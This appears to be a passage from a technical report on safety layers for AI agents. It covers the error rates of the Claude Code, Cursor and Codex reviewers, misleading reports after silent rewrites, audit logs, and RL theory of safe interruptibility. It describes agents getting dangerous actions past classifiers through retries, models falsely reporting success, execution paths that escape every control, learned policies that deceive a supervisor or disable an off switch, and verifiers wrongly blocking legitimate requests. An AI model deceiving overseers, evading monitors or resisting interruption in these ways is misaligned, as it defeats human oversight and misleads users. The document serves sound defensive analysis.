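A layer that halted the agent at every block would therefore end more than half of these sessions unnecessarily. If the layer returns the denial instead, the agent retries once after each wrong block. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds another way, though it gives no figure. This approach also depends on the second stage, because with the first stage alone, a session of 200 harmless calls would contain about 17 wrong blocks, and the agent would often reach the limit of 20 from wrong blocks alone.

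The calculation treats 0.4% as the rate per checked call. Anthropic describes its sample only as real tool calls, and if some of those skipped the classifier, the rate per checked call must be higher than 0.4%.

The assumption that wrong blocks are independent is the weaker one. If it held, three in a row would occur in about one session in 80,000. But according to Anthropic, repeated denials for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks some context. For example, if a company's storage server isn't on the list of trusted destinations, the classifier may reject every upload to it. Wrong blocks then affect fewer than 55% of sessions, but in those sessions retrying doesn't help, because the agent's command was already fine. Someone has to add the server to the list, so it makes sense to call a human after only three blocks.

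Retries also make it more likely that a dangerous action gets through. With a miss rate of 17%, an agent that tries three different overeager actions has a 43% chance of getting at least one through before the limit stops it, again assuming independent errors. An agent that follows the instruction in the denial would stop sooner, but Anthropic has not published how often agents follow it.

About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a denial, which Anthropic also cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false positives alone could produce that figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4% per call, a session with 26 checked calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block.

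### Auto mode compared with human approvers

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. In March, Anthropic called auto mode a clear improvement for people who had been running Claude Code with no checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In August 2026 it published a study suggesting that few people review every action carefully.

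A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
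|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers looking after their own production database may read more carefully. The study also measured only dangerous commands, and a classifier that blocks too much can still score well on those.

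Anthropic's data from real use points the same way, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

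On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on nearly all plans. Unattended runs start in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise. In these manual runs, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval and wasn't approved in advance. The March error rates are for a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the classifier now uses Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

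### Cursor's reviewer

Cursor's classifier, also a small language model, can open files and search the project before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give the example of `python script.py`, where safety depends on what the file contains. Claude Code's classifier can judge a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, because writing it was a tool call, but it presumably knows much less about a script that was already there. But reading files also exposes a classifier to any instructions planted in them.

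Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and returns an explanation to the agent, which can often narrow the action or use a different tool. Only about 7% of chats include any interruption for the user. Gomes and McPeak do not report how many of the blocks were wrong or how many dangerous actions got through.

Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of its own development work, along with synthetic dangerous cases. It also ran the same cases repeatedly. When the classifier was inconsistent, such as allowing an action six times and blocking it four times, Cursor usually found that the instructions were too vague and tightened them. Consistency matters for any layer that returns denials, because an agent may otherwise get a blocked action through just by repeating the call.

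### Codex's reviewer

Codex relies more on a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that the agent's commands can reach. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review. When the agent needs to go outside the sandbox, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow the action.

Trębacz and colleagues describe an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other 3 it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Across the whole internal deployment, agents recovered from more than half of denials.

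The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, more than the 97% that Anthropic treats as a sign of fatigue in human reviewers. The two rates cover different actions, but the comparison shows that an approval rate is a poor measure of review quality. The reviewer correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but this does not show that it is better than Claude Code's classifier, which was tested on real cases.

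OpenAI's reviewer receives more of the session than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Anthropic removes the agent's messages and the tool outputs from what its classifier receives. Neither company has published a test of the two designs on the same cases.

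| | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Most reads, most edits in the project, actions the user's rules allow | Many commands covered by allow rules or a sandbox | Anything the sandbox permits |
| Returned to the agent | Usually the name of the rule, with an instruction to find a safer path | An explanation | The reviewer's reasoning, with an instruction to find a safer path or ask the user |
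| After repeated denials | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | No published limit | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Published blocking rate | 0.4% of harmless calls | About 4% of reviewed actions | About 1% of reviewed actions |

The rates in the last row cannot be used to rank the systems, because Claude Code's figure counts only wrong blocks while the others count all blocks, and each vendor sends a different mix of actions to its reviewer. All of the figures come from the vendors. No vendor compared returning a denial and its reason with halting the agent or denying without a reason, so the recoveries show that agents can often continue after a denial, but not how much the explanation helped.

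Codex gives its agent the most explicit instructions. After a denial, the agent must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative. Otherwise it must stop and ask. If the review times out, Codex reports that separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not show that the action is unsafe.

A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The retry goes back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still deny the action if the rules don't let users override that kind of denial.

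## What the user is told and what the log shows

The user usually learns about a rejected action from the agent's final message for the task. An auditor reviewing the task months later depends on what the host stored. Both accounts can be wrong even if the safety layer stopped every forbidden payment.

### Lies, honest mistakes and withheld changes

Suppose the layer has cut the payment of 70 to 40, and the agent tells its user, "I have paid the invoice in full." The supplier will eventually send a reminder for the missing 30. Responsibility for the false message depends on what the agent had read and who controlled what it read.

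If the transcript contains a receipt for 40 and a note about the budget, the agent had the correct information. It lies if it contradicts that information in order to mislead the user. Whether a language model can intend anything is disputed, but one can check whether the truth was in its transcript. The layer's builder has done nothing wrong here. A program can't pay a late fee, so responsibility falls on the company that trained the model and the company that deployed it. The agent may instead have overlooked the note, especially in a long transcript, in which case its statement is false but not a lie. The transcript alone may not show which happened.

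After a silent rewrite, the agent's report to the user is false but sincere, because it follows from the agent's transcript. Whoever configured the layer to change payments without telling the agent is responsible for the false report. If a bug in the host changed the amount, the host's developer is responsible. Checking the bank balance might not have helped, because a balance that doesn't fit the agent's transcript may only lead it to distrust the balance tool. But the agent could reasonably have made a weaker claim, such as "I requested a payment of 70 and the tool reported success", which is true with or without the rewrite.

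The operator of the safety layer, perhaps the company's finance department, has both figures. If it tells nobody, it may never state anything false, but it has caused the user's false belief and could correct it with one line of text. It deceives the user through an agent that reports sincerely. An agent's honest mistake usually involves this kind of deception, but not always. If a bug caused the mistake, nobody is withholding anything because nobody knows about it.

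An operator can also tell the agent that a payment was cut and instruct it to keep quiet about it. The agent can then leave out the reason, but it can't honestly say the invoice was paid in full. If it says so on the operator's instruction, both are at fault. A user who set the budget and asked for automatic cuts may not want a message about each one, but hasn't agreed to be told that an invoice is settled when it isn't.

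### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026. The current version has five values, including honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The invoice message is a report on what the model did about a payment, so honesty and transparency apply to it.

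The update also revised the guidance on communicating side effects, according to the release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). That guidance dates from September 2025, when OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that, under these principles, an agent should minimise irreversible actions and disclose them. The same update changed how models refuse, partly to make them more transparent about safety boundaries.

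The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec required a model to say explicitly when it was not doing what the user asked, instead of silently giving a worse response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old, so this requirement probably remains.

These principles concern the model's own conduct, but a safety layer belongs to whoever deploys the model. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages. It encouraged outside developers to follow the same principles but did not require them to. A company that silently cut its agent's payments would therefore have gone against the spirit of the Spec but broken no binding rule in it, although OpenAI's usage policies might still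 have applied.

Models also do not always follow a written aim. In tests from March 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the Spec 87% of the time, up from 72% for the much older GPT-4o. These figures cover the whole Spec, including tone and personality, so the rate for honest reporting could be higher or lower.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more direct about partial help. When Claude declines all or part of a task, it should say so rather than quietly deliver a worse result, but it does not have to give its reasons. The constitution calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". It also lists honesty about what one did and didn't do as a habit of a good professional. On long tasks, Claude may report that it sees no way to do the work as specified, which Anthropic prefers to getting around a safeguard. An agent with 40 left in the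 budget and an invoice for 70 can therefore finish acceptably by telling its user that it could not pay.

Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can restrict what it does and discusses. Whatever they instruct, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that users can look for help elsewhere.

Anthropic also writes in the constitution that it cares about being honest with Claude and will try to tell it what it needs to know about its situation. It weighs this against other aims, such as testing Claude in artificial scenarios that would be too dangerous to run for real. That reason does not apply to a silent rewrite in a live payment system. Yet Anthropic's own developer tools let a customer change Claude's call without telling Claude. This does not strictly contradict the constitution, which states Anthropic's intentions and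 does not set rules for customers' software, but it makes Claude's honesty towards users depend on the customer's settings.

### When agents report success falsely

OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a test similar to the invoice case. Testers gave models tasks that needed a web browser, disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, and checked whether the models' answers disclosed that the tool had not worked. The older o3 model gave deceptive answers in about 61% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in about 11%.

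Both models are now well out of date, and a broken tool is not quite the same as a denied action. An error code leaves open the possibility that something got through, whereas "Not executed" does not, so false reports would probably be less common after a clearly worded denial, though the test doesn't measure this. It does show that a true transcript is not enough to ensure an accurate answer, because the models had received the errors and some answers still treated the search as successful.

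An agent can also give a false report even when no call has failed. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that its safety layer checks only calls that change data. If an airline's agent promises a refund and never issues it, the layer has no call to check. The customer has been told something false, and the layer's log shows nothing unusual.

The most dependable remedy is for the host, not the agent, to report the facts that matter. The host can show the user a receipt directly from the payment system, such as "Paid 40 of 70; 30 owing". The agent then only has to explain the result, and a lie or mistake about the payment would contradict the receipt on the same screen.

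### The case for not disclosing

There are good reasons not to tell the user about an intervention, and privacy is the simplest. If the layer removed another customer's account number from a call, an overly specific explanation could reveal that the other customer exists. Sometimes disclosure is illegal. For example, a bank that reports a suspicious payment to the authorities generally may not tell the customer about the report.

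Security is another reason, because an attacker who learns which pattern set off a classifier can avoid it next time. Even a bare refusal reveals some information. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) mentions a published attack that extracts information solely from which actions a control denies.

The usual reply is that an operator can disclose that it made a change without disclosing why, which answers most of the privacy argument. The bank can keep its reasons private and still tell the customer that the payment has not gone through, so it never needs to claim otherwise. Anthropic's constitution makes the same distinction for Claude. In the invoice example, "A company rule reduced this payment to 40; 30 is still owing" gives the user everything they need to deal with the supplier without revealing anything about the budget.

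The reply is weaker if only one rule produces the message, since the message then identifies the rule. An operator can reduce this problem by using the same wording for several causes. Claude Code returns only the name of a rule, which is a similar compromise.

Silently rewriting payments can also reveal a secret limit to an attacker while hiding it from the honest agent and its user. Suppose a rule refuses any single payment above a secret limit, which is a whole number from 1 to 100. An attacker who directs payments to their own account could find the limit by trying 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the outcome, and so on. Seven attempts are enough, because 2⁷ = 128 exceeds the 100 possible limits. If the layer instead silently cuts each payment to the largest amount allowed, the attacker can request 100 once and read the limit off their bank statement.

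Sometimes even the existence of an intervention must stay secret for a while, such as when an operator is watching an intruder inside a decoy system. The operator can still tell someone else, such as the security team or the account's owner, and can tell the user afterwards. It needs a complete record to do either.

### What a log has to contain

An auditor reconstructing the invoice payment needs to answer several questions, and each one needs its own entry. The table assumes a silent rewrite.

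| Entry | For the invoice | What the auditor can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Pay the supplier 70 | What the agent tried to do |
| Rule and version | Budget rule, version 3: total at most 100 | Whether the layer applied the rule in force that day |
| Facts used | 60 already spent | Whether the rule really required a change |
| Verdict | Failed; reduce to 40 | Whether the layer or a bug caused the difference |
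| Executed action | Pay the supplier 40 | What the layer sent to the bank |
| Message to the agent | "Payment completed" | Whether the agent's report was a lie or an honest mistake |
| Result | Bank accepted 40 | Whether the money moved |

The version matters because rules change. If the company raises the budget to 150 a month later, an auditor with only the current rule would calculate that 60 + 70 = 130 was allowed and conclude that the layer had malfunctioned. Each entry also needs a time and an identifier that links it to the user's request. The layer should record its decision before the tool runs, as LeanGuard does, because otherwise a crash between the payment and the log entry would leave the payment without a record.

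Tallam's architecture specifies that the record of an action holds the whole chain of people and agents on whose authority it ran, the decision, the clauses of the rules behind that decision, a report from each component that had to carry it out, identifiers linking the record to related ones, and a digital signature. Each record is also linked cryptographically to its neighbours, so deleting or reordering one breaks the links. Corrections go into a new record that refers to the old one, which is left unchanged.

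Tallam notes that a log of outcomes alone would miss interventions such as a changed argument. But the listed fields don't include the message that the agent received, which is a strange omission because the design can change what the agent reads about its own actions. An auditor using Tallam's record could establish that the supplier got 40 because of the budget rule, but would have to infer from the type of intervention what the agent had read.

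The architecture also allows the layer to edit a record before signing it, for example to remove personal data. That is sensible, but the record should then show that something is missing, because the signature proves only that nobody has changed the record since it was signed.

Many hosts store the agent's transcript instead of keeping a separate log. The layer's response to a rejected action then determines how much information an auditor loses.

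| Response | What is missing from the stored transcript |
|---|---|
| Mask | Any sign that the agent would have paid more than 40 |
| Discard the call and sample again | The rejected call for 70 |
| Silent rewrite, original call kept | The payment of 40, the rule, and the fact that anything changed |
| Silent rewrite, call replaced | The proposal of 70, the rule, and the fact that anything changed |
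| Disclosed rewrite | The rule's version and the facts used, unless the note gives them |
| Halt | The reason, which goes to the program that started the agent |
| Bare denial | The rule that the call broke |
| Return | Usually only the rule's version and the source of the facts |
| Ask a human | Who answered, and what the screen showed them |

A silent rewrite that keeps the original call in the transcript damages the record most, because it makes the transcript wrong as well as incomplete. The transcript shows a payment of 70 that never took place. Returning the action to the agent does the least damage, because an auditor can see why the action was rejected by reading the same message that helps the agent revise its plan.

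### How PolicyGuard and ToolGuard count violations

Two safety layers for the same customer-service tasks show how much it can matter which record a check reads. Kang and colleagues built PolicyGuard, in which a second language model reads the conversation before any call that changes data. The model then either allows the call, or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation. They compared it with ToolGuard, an earlier system that checks calls with generated Python code and can't read the conversation.

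Both systems tell the agent when they block a call, but they store the run differently. ToolGuard leaves the blocked call in the record, followed by a result that begins "POLICY VIOLATION:". PolicyGuard removes the agent's turn from the record and doesn't store the error message it sends to the agent. The agent still has that message in its working context and can act on it. With PolicyGuard, only a separate log kept by the verifier records the block.

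PolicyGuard is thus the reverse of a silent rewrite, because the agent is well informed but someone reading the run does not know that anything happened. The table shows blocked calls as a share of attempted changes over 200 runs of the airline tasks for each combination.

| Agent | ToolGuard, record of the run | PolicyGuard, record of the run | PolicyGuard, verifier's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 173 of 234 (74%) | 0 of 136 | 109 of 247 (44%) |
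| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 205 of 261 (79%) | 0 of 163 | 96 of 259 (37%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 of 218 (71%) | 0 of 132 | 182 of 315 (58%) |

An auditor with only the records of the runs would wrongly conclude that agents under PolicyGuard never attempted anything forbidden. With no safety layer, GPT 5.4 attempted 153 changes. Under PolicyGuard, the verifier's log shows 247 attempts, because the agent often tried again after a block, but the run records show only 136. The auditor would therefore also wrongly conclude that PolicyGuard reduced the number of attempts.

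Kang and colleagues are open about this. They keep separate counts of attempts and executed calls, and warn that mixing them gives wrong results. The danger arises when someone later copies the runs into an archive or a training set without the verifier's log.

The two files don't match exactly. For GPT 5.4, the verifier passed 138 calls, but the record of the runs contains only 136 attempts; for Gemini, the figures are 133 and 132. One possible cause is that PolicyGuard removes the whole turn when it blocks a call. If the agent wrote two calls in one turn and the verifier passed one before blocking the other, the passed call would disappear too. A shared identifier on every call would let an auditor check this quickly.

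### Why a block is not the same as a violation

ToolGuard's "violation" label gives more information than PolicyGuard's missing entry, but it assumes that the block was correct. Of the 173 GPT 5.4 calls that ToolGuard blocked, 161 came in tasks where the customer was entitled to a change. Some of those calls may still have broken a procedure, for instance because the agent had not yet asked for confirmation. But ToolGuard lowered the agents' success on such tasks in two of the three comparisons, which suggests that many of the "violations" were legitimate requests.

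PolicyGuard also makes this kind of mistake. In one task, the customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." The verifier blocked the change because this was not literally the word "yes". In another, it required the agent to offer travel insurance again, with the price and benefits, after the customer had declined it. Kang and colleagues could find these errors because the log contained the verifier's reasons. If it had contained only the word "block", they would have counted both as violations.

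The verifier can also approve a call wrongly, and then the call's result shows what happened. One agent claimed that a gift card with a balance of $200 would cover a fare difference of $192, and the verifier accepted this. The booking system returned an error because the balance was not enough. In another run, the verifier accepted the agent's unsupported claim that a certain flight existed on the requested date, and the booking system could not find the flight. Neither call changed any data, but a log that recorded only the verdicts would have shown both changes as approved.

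Records of what the agent looked up can show whether it skipped a required check, such as opening a reservation before cancelling it. In tasks that needed a change, GPT 5.4 with no safety layer skipped a required check before 34% of the changes it executed. Some of these runs still ended correctly, so the final state of the database would not show that a check had been skipped.

The log should also include the safety layer's own look-ups. ToolGuard's checks read customer and booking data through the airline's tools, but none of these reads appear in the record of the run. Kang and colleagues estimate from its code that, with the three agents in the table, it makes about 7 to 9 of these reads per task that needs a change. If a customer asks who has opened their file, the answer should include the safety layer. PolicyGuard's log also poses a privacy risk because its verifier reads the full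 conversation, and Kang and colleagues advise protecting that log as carefully as the agent's own data.

### Actions that no safety layer checks

Even a complete log of the calls that reach the safety layer can leave out much of what the agent did. For example, if the agent writes a script that contacts the bank directly, the payment never passes through the payment tool, so the layer doesn't record it.

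Toyoda and colleagues set out to measure this gap. They list 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a direct network connection, or a process that keeps running after its call has ended. They then compare eight arrangements of controls. These range from no control to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system. In between are gateways between the agent and its tools, and permission checks inside the agent software.

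By their analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every control outside the kernel, however one combines them:

- file and network operations that the agent software carries out itself
- requests that go through a helper program on the same machine
- jobs that the agent hands to a scheduler, to run later
- background processes that outlive the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent software

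The first entry looks too pessimistic for some products. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's file edits as an example, but Claude Code checks edits outside the project folder before they run.

They tested the arrangements with 15 fixed actions. A script replayed the actions through real agent software, so that no language model could vary them, and a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. They then checked the control's own log against the sensor's record. A denial counted only if the sensor found no trace of the action. Before each run, the control had to refuse a test action and log the refusal, because a control that has started but isn't yet enforcing would produce false results.

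Permission checks in the agent software and a gateway in front of the tools together covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions ran unchecked, including starting processes, writing files, reading credentials and opening network connections.

The kernel control missed no fewer actions. It allowed six, denied one and missed eight. But it missed a different set, namely all seven tool calls and one network message of a type it does not monitor. If each arrangement works as well alongside the other as it did alone, together they would miss only that message. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining layers in this way but did not test this combination.

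The 15 actions were a test set, so eight out of 15 is not an estimate of how many of an agent's actions go unchecked in practice. A customer-service agent that can only call tools would have far fewer ways around its controls than a coding agent with a shell. The tests also covered only 4 of the 15 paths, so the analysis of the other 11 is untested. "Checked" means only that the action went through a control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

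The kernel's records also can't replace the other logs. They contain file names and network addresses but not the tool's name or the session, and they include the activity of unrelated programs. An auditor could learn from them that some process contacted the bank at 14:02, but not that the agent was paying an invoice.

Tallam requires a log to distinguish a missing record from an action that did not happen. Links between records help, because an auditor who finds a link to a record they don't have can tell that it is missing. The links can't reveal an action that never reached the layer. To find a payment that the bill-paying agent made without going through the layer, the auditor has to compare the layer's log with the bank statement.

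### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system presents a risk, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the organisation that uses the system. Other articles require both of them to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

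Article 12 lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not expressly require a log to record both the proposed and the executed action. But if a layer rewrites actions, a log with only one of the two would arguably fall short, because a difference between them is one of the clearest signs that something has gone wrong.

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Approval fatigue among Claude Code's users suggests that an "approve" button alone does not ensure effective oversight. A silent rewrite creates a different problem, because even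 an attentive supervisor who reads that the agent paid 70 can't interpret its output correctly.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An agent that pays a company's invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that decides which customers may pay in instalments could.

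## What an agent in training learns from each response

When an agent is still in training, a safety layer's response to one action also affects the agent's later behavior, because training updates the policy based on what followed each action. The agent may learn to act as if the layer did not exist, to rely on it, or to work against it. Theoretical work on this problem began with a simpler safety device, the off switch.

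### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a human switches it off and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still prefers that it fetch the outside boxes. A robot that could reach its off switch might learn to disable it to avoid losing reward.

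Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the environment. With s for the state and a for the action, the executed action follows

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the policy the operator imposes (such as "stop moving"), I(s) is the chance that an interruption begins in state s, and θ is a cap on that chance. The cap starts below 1 so that the agent can still try everything, and rises towards 1 as training goes on.

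An agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, its policy approaches the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Such an agent neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

Some common algorithms already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and update the estimate after each step using the value of the next state. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action there, so an interruption at the next step doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, so an interruption does lower it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, rather than the one the operator imposed.

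They also proved that an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment can be made safely interruptible. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must resist being switched off. They left open whether the same holds for policy-search methods, which include the usual algorithms for training language agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to several agents that learn together.

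### The modified-action model

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalised the idea from interruptions to any change between the proposed and the executed action. They add one function to the standard Markov decision process:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π

Without a safety layer, P_A is π(a | s). Masking and replacement each correspond to a different P_A. P_A takes the whole policy as an input, so it can also represent a supervisor who tests how the agent would behave in other states before letting it act.

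In an ordinary environment, several mathematical definitions of a good policy agree. Once something modifies the actions, they come apart. Langlois and Everitt compare four:

| Objective | Example algorithm | What the learner assumes about the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Nothing; it compares total rewards |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | The agent takes the best one |
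| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | It comes from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | It is the one that was executed |

Evolution strategies try many slightly different policies and keep those that score well. Virtual Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's modified version of Sarsa, and Empirical Sarsa is the standard version.

A learner can avoid modification in two ways. It can steer towards states where the safety layer has less control, for example by disabling a switch, or it can adjust its proposals so that the layer lets them through. Reward maximisation creates an incentive to do both. The empirical objective creates only the incentive to steer, because it accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores the one at the current step. The other two objectives create neither incentive, because their equations do not contain P_A and their solutions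 are therefore the policies that would be best without a safety layer.

Langlois and Everitt derived these incentives from diagrams of cause and effect. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) questioned how reliable such diagrams are, since one diagram can fit two systems with different incentives. They also redrew Langlois and Everitt's diagram to make clear that the agent doesn't observe the modification when it chooses an action. Their criticism doesn't affect the result for Q-learning, because that result follows from the equations.

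### A worked example

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal, and the direct route runs through a corridor. Half the time, an operator stops the robot in the corridor and it gets nothing. The robot can also take a detour to disable the operator's off switch first, which lowers the reward from 10 to 8.

In the corridor, going forward leads to 10 and waiting leads to 0. An interruption replaces "forward" with "wait". The learners value the direct route as follows:

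- **Q-learning:** the larger of 10 and 0, which is 10
- **Virtual Sarsa:** 10, because the robot's own policy is to go forward
- **Empirical Sarsa:** ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- **Reward maximisation:** 5, the average of what the robot earned

All four algorithms value the detour at 8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa therefore take the direct route and earn 5 on average, while the other two take the detour to disable the switch and earn 8.

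What the agent learns depends on what the training record contains. If the record lists "forward" even when the operator made the robot wait, "forward" appears to earn 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Q-learning's estimate for "forward" falls to 5, and a robot trained this way also disables the switch.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether agents learn to avoid being interrupted. The agent crossed a small grid to a goal worth 50 points, losing 1 point per step. On the way, it had to enter a cell where it had a 50% chance of being held until the end of the episode. It could prevent this by first taking a longer path over a button that disabled the interruption. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, a relative of Q-learning, avoided pressing it only after the researchers changed their code to record the executed action instead of the one the agent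 had proposed.

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. Langlois and Everitt used it to show that the contrast Leike and colleagues drew between on-policy and off-policy learning does not determine which agents ignore interruptions.

### Experiments with an overseer

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a small game about oversight. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or for real, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 points in simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before any real task, a supervisor simulates the agent's policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

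The table shows what each algorithm learned, which was the same in all 100 training runs. The average rewards follow from the rules of the game.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | For real | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real task | Behaves honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
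| Honest policy, for comparison | Real task | Behaves honestly | Behaves honestly | 1.8 |

Evolution strategies found the policy that deceives the supervisor, although the algorithm has no model of the supervisor and only keeps policies that score well. It needed orders of magnitude more training than the other algorithms. The Empirical Sarsa agent moved to the place without oversight. The Q-learning agent kept trying to exploit the flaw and kept getting caught. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning outcome is the best of the three despite its low reward, because the supervisor can see that something is wrong with the reward.

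An agent that ignores changes to its actions can also fail to avoid harmful ones. In a second game, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky on its way to a goal, which earns a small reward but makes 90% of its later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone in a version of the earlier grid, but they also drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A robot that ignores changes to its actions will likewise not learn to protect its motors.

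A designer can sometimes get both right by choosing what to record. If the record contains the action that the drunk agent intended, Q-learning treats the agent's stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the modification depends on nothing beyond the agent's policy in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who simulates the policy in other states.

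### Why ignoring a safety layer is not enough

Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the reward function was correct and that the interruptions were unrelated to the task. The robot's owner wants it to go outside as if it never rained. But a safety layer usually intervenes because the proposed action is bad. If the bill-paying agent ignores the layer, it keeps proposing 70 whenever that would earn more, and only the layer keeps it within the budget.

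The proofs for Q-learning also assume that the agent keeps executing every action in every state, so Orseau and Armstrong capped the chance of an interruption. A safety layer that never lets a forbidden payment through violates this assumption. As with masking, the agent gets no data about such payments, so it never learns what reward they would bring.

If the check is itself a learned model, the agent can learn to get around it. Langlois and Everitt cite a 2017 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the learned filter supervising it.

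### When the filter is removed

Huang and Ontañón's game-playing agents made many invalid selections after their mask was removed, and the effects of removing a filter can be far worse with robots. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin trained simulated robot teams to reach their goals without colliding, while a filter replaced each unsafe set of movements with the closest safe one. When they removed the filter from agents trained with the SAC algorithm, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

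The paper gives two causes. Action aliasing hides the harm that unsafe proposals would do, so the learner overvalues them. The filter also keeps the robots away from near-collisions, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover from one.

The researchers address each cause separately. The policy learns only from executed actions, using a method that never estimates the value of an action missing from the data. The researchers also invent situations in which robots are about to hit something, run the filter on them, and train the policy to copy its output. No robot has to enter these situations, so training stays free of collisions.

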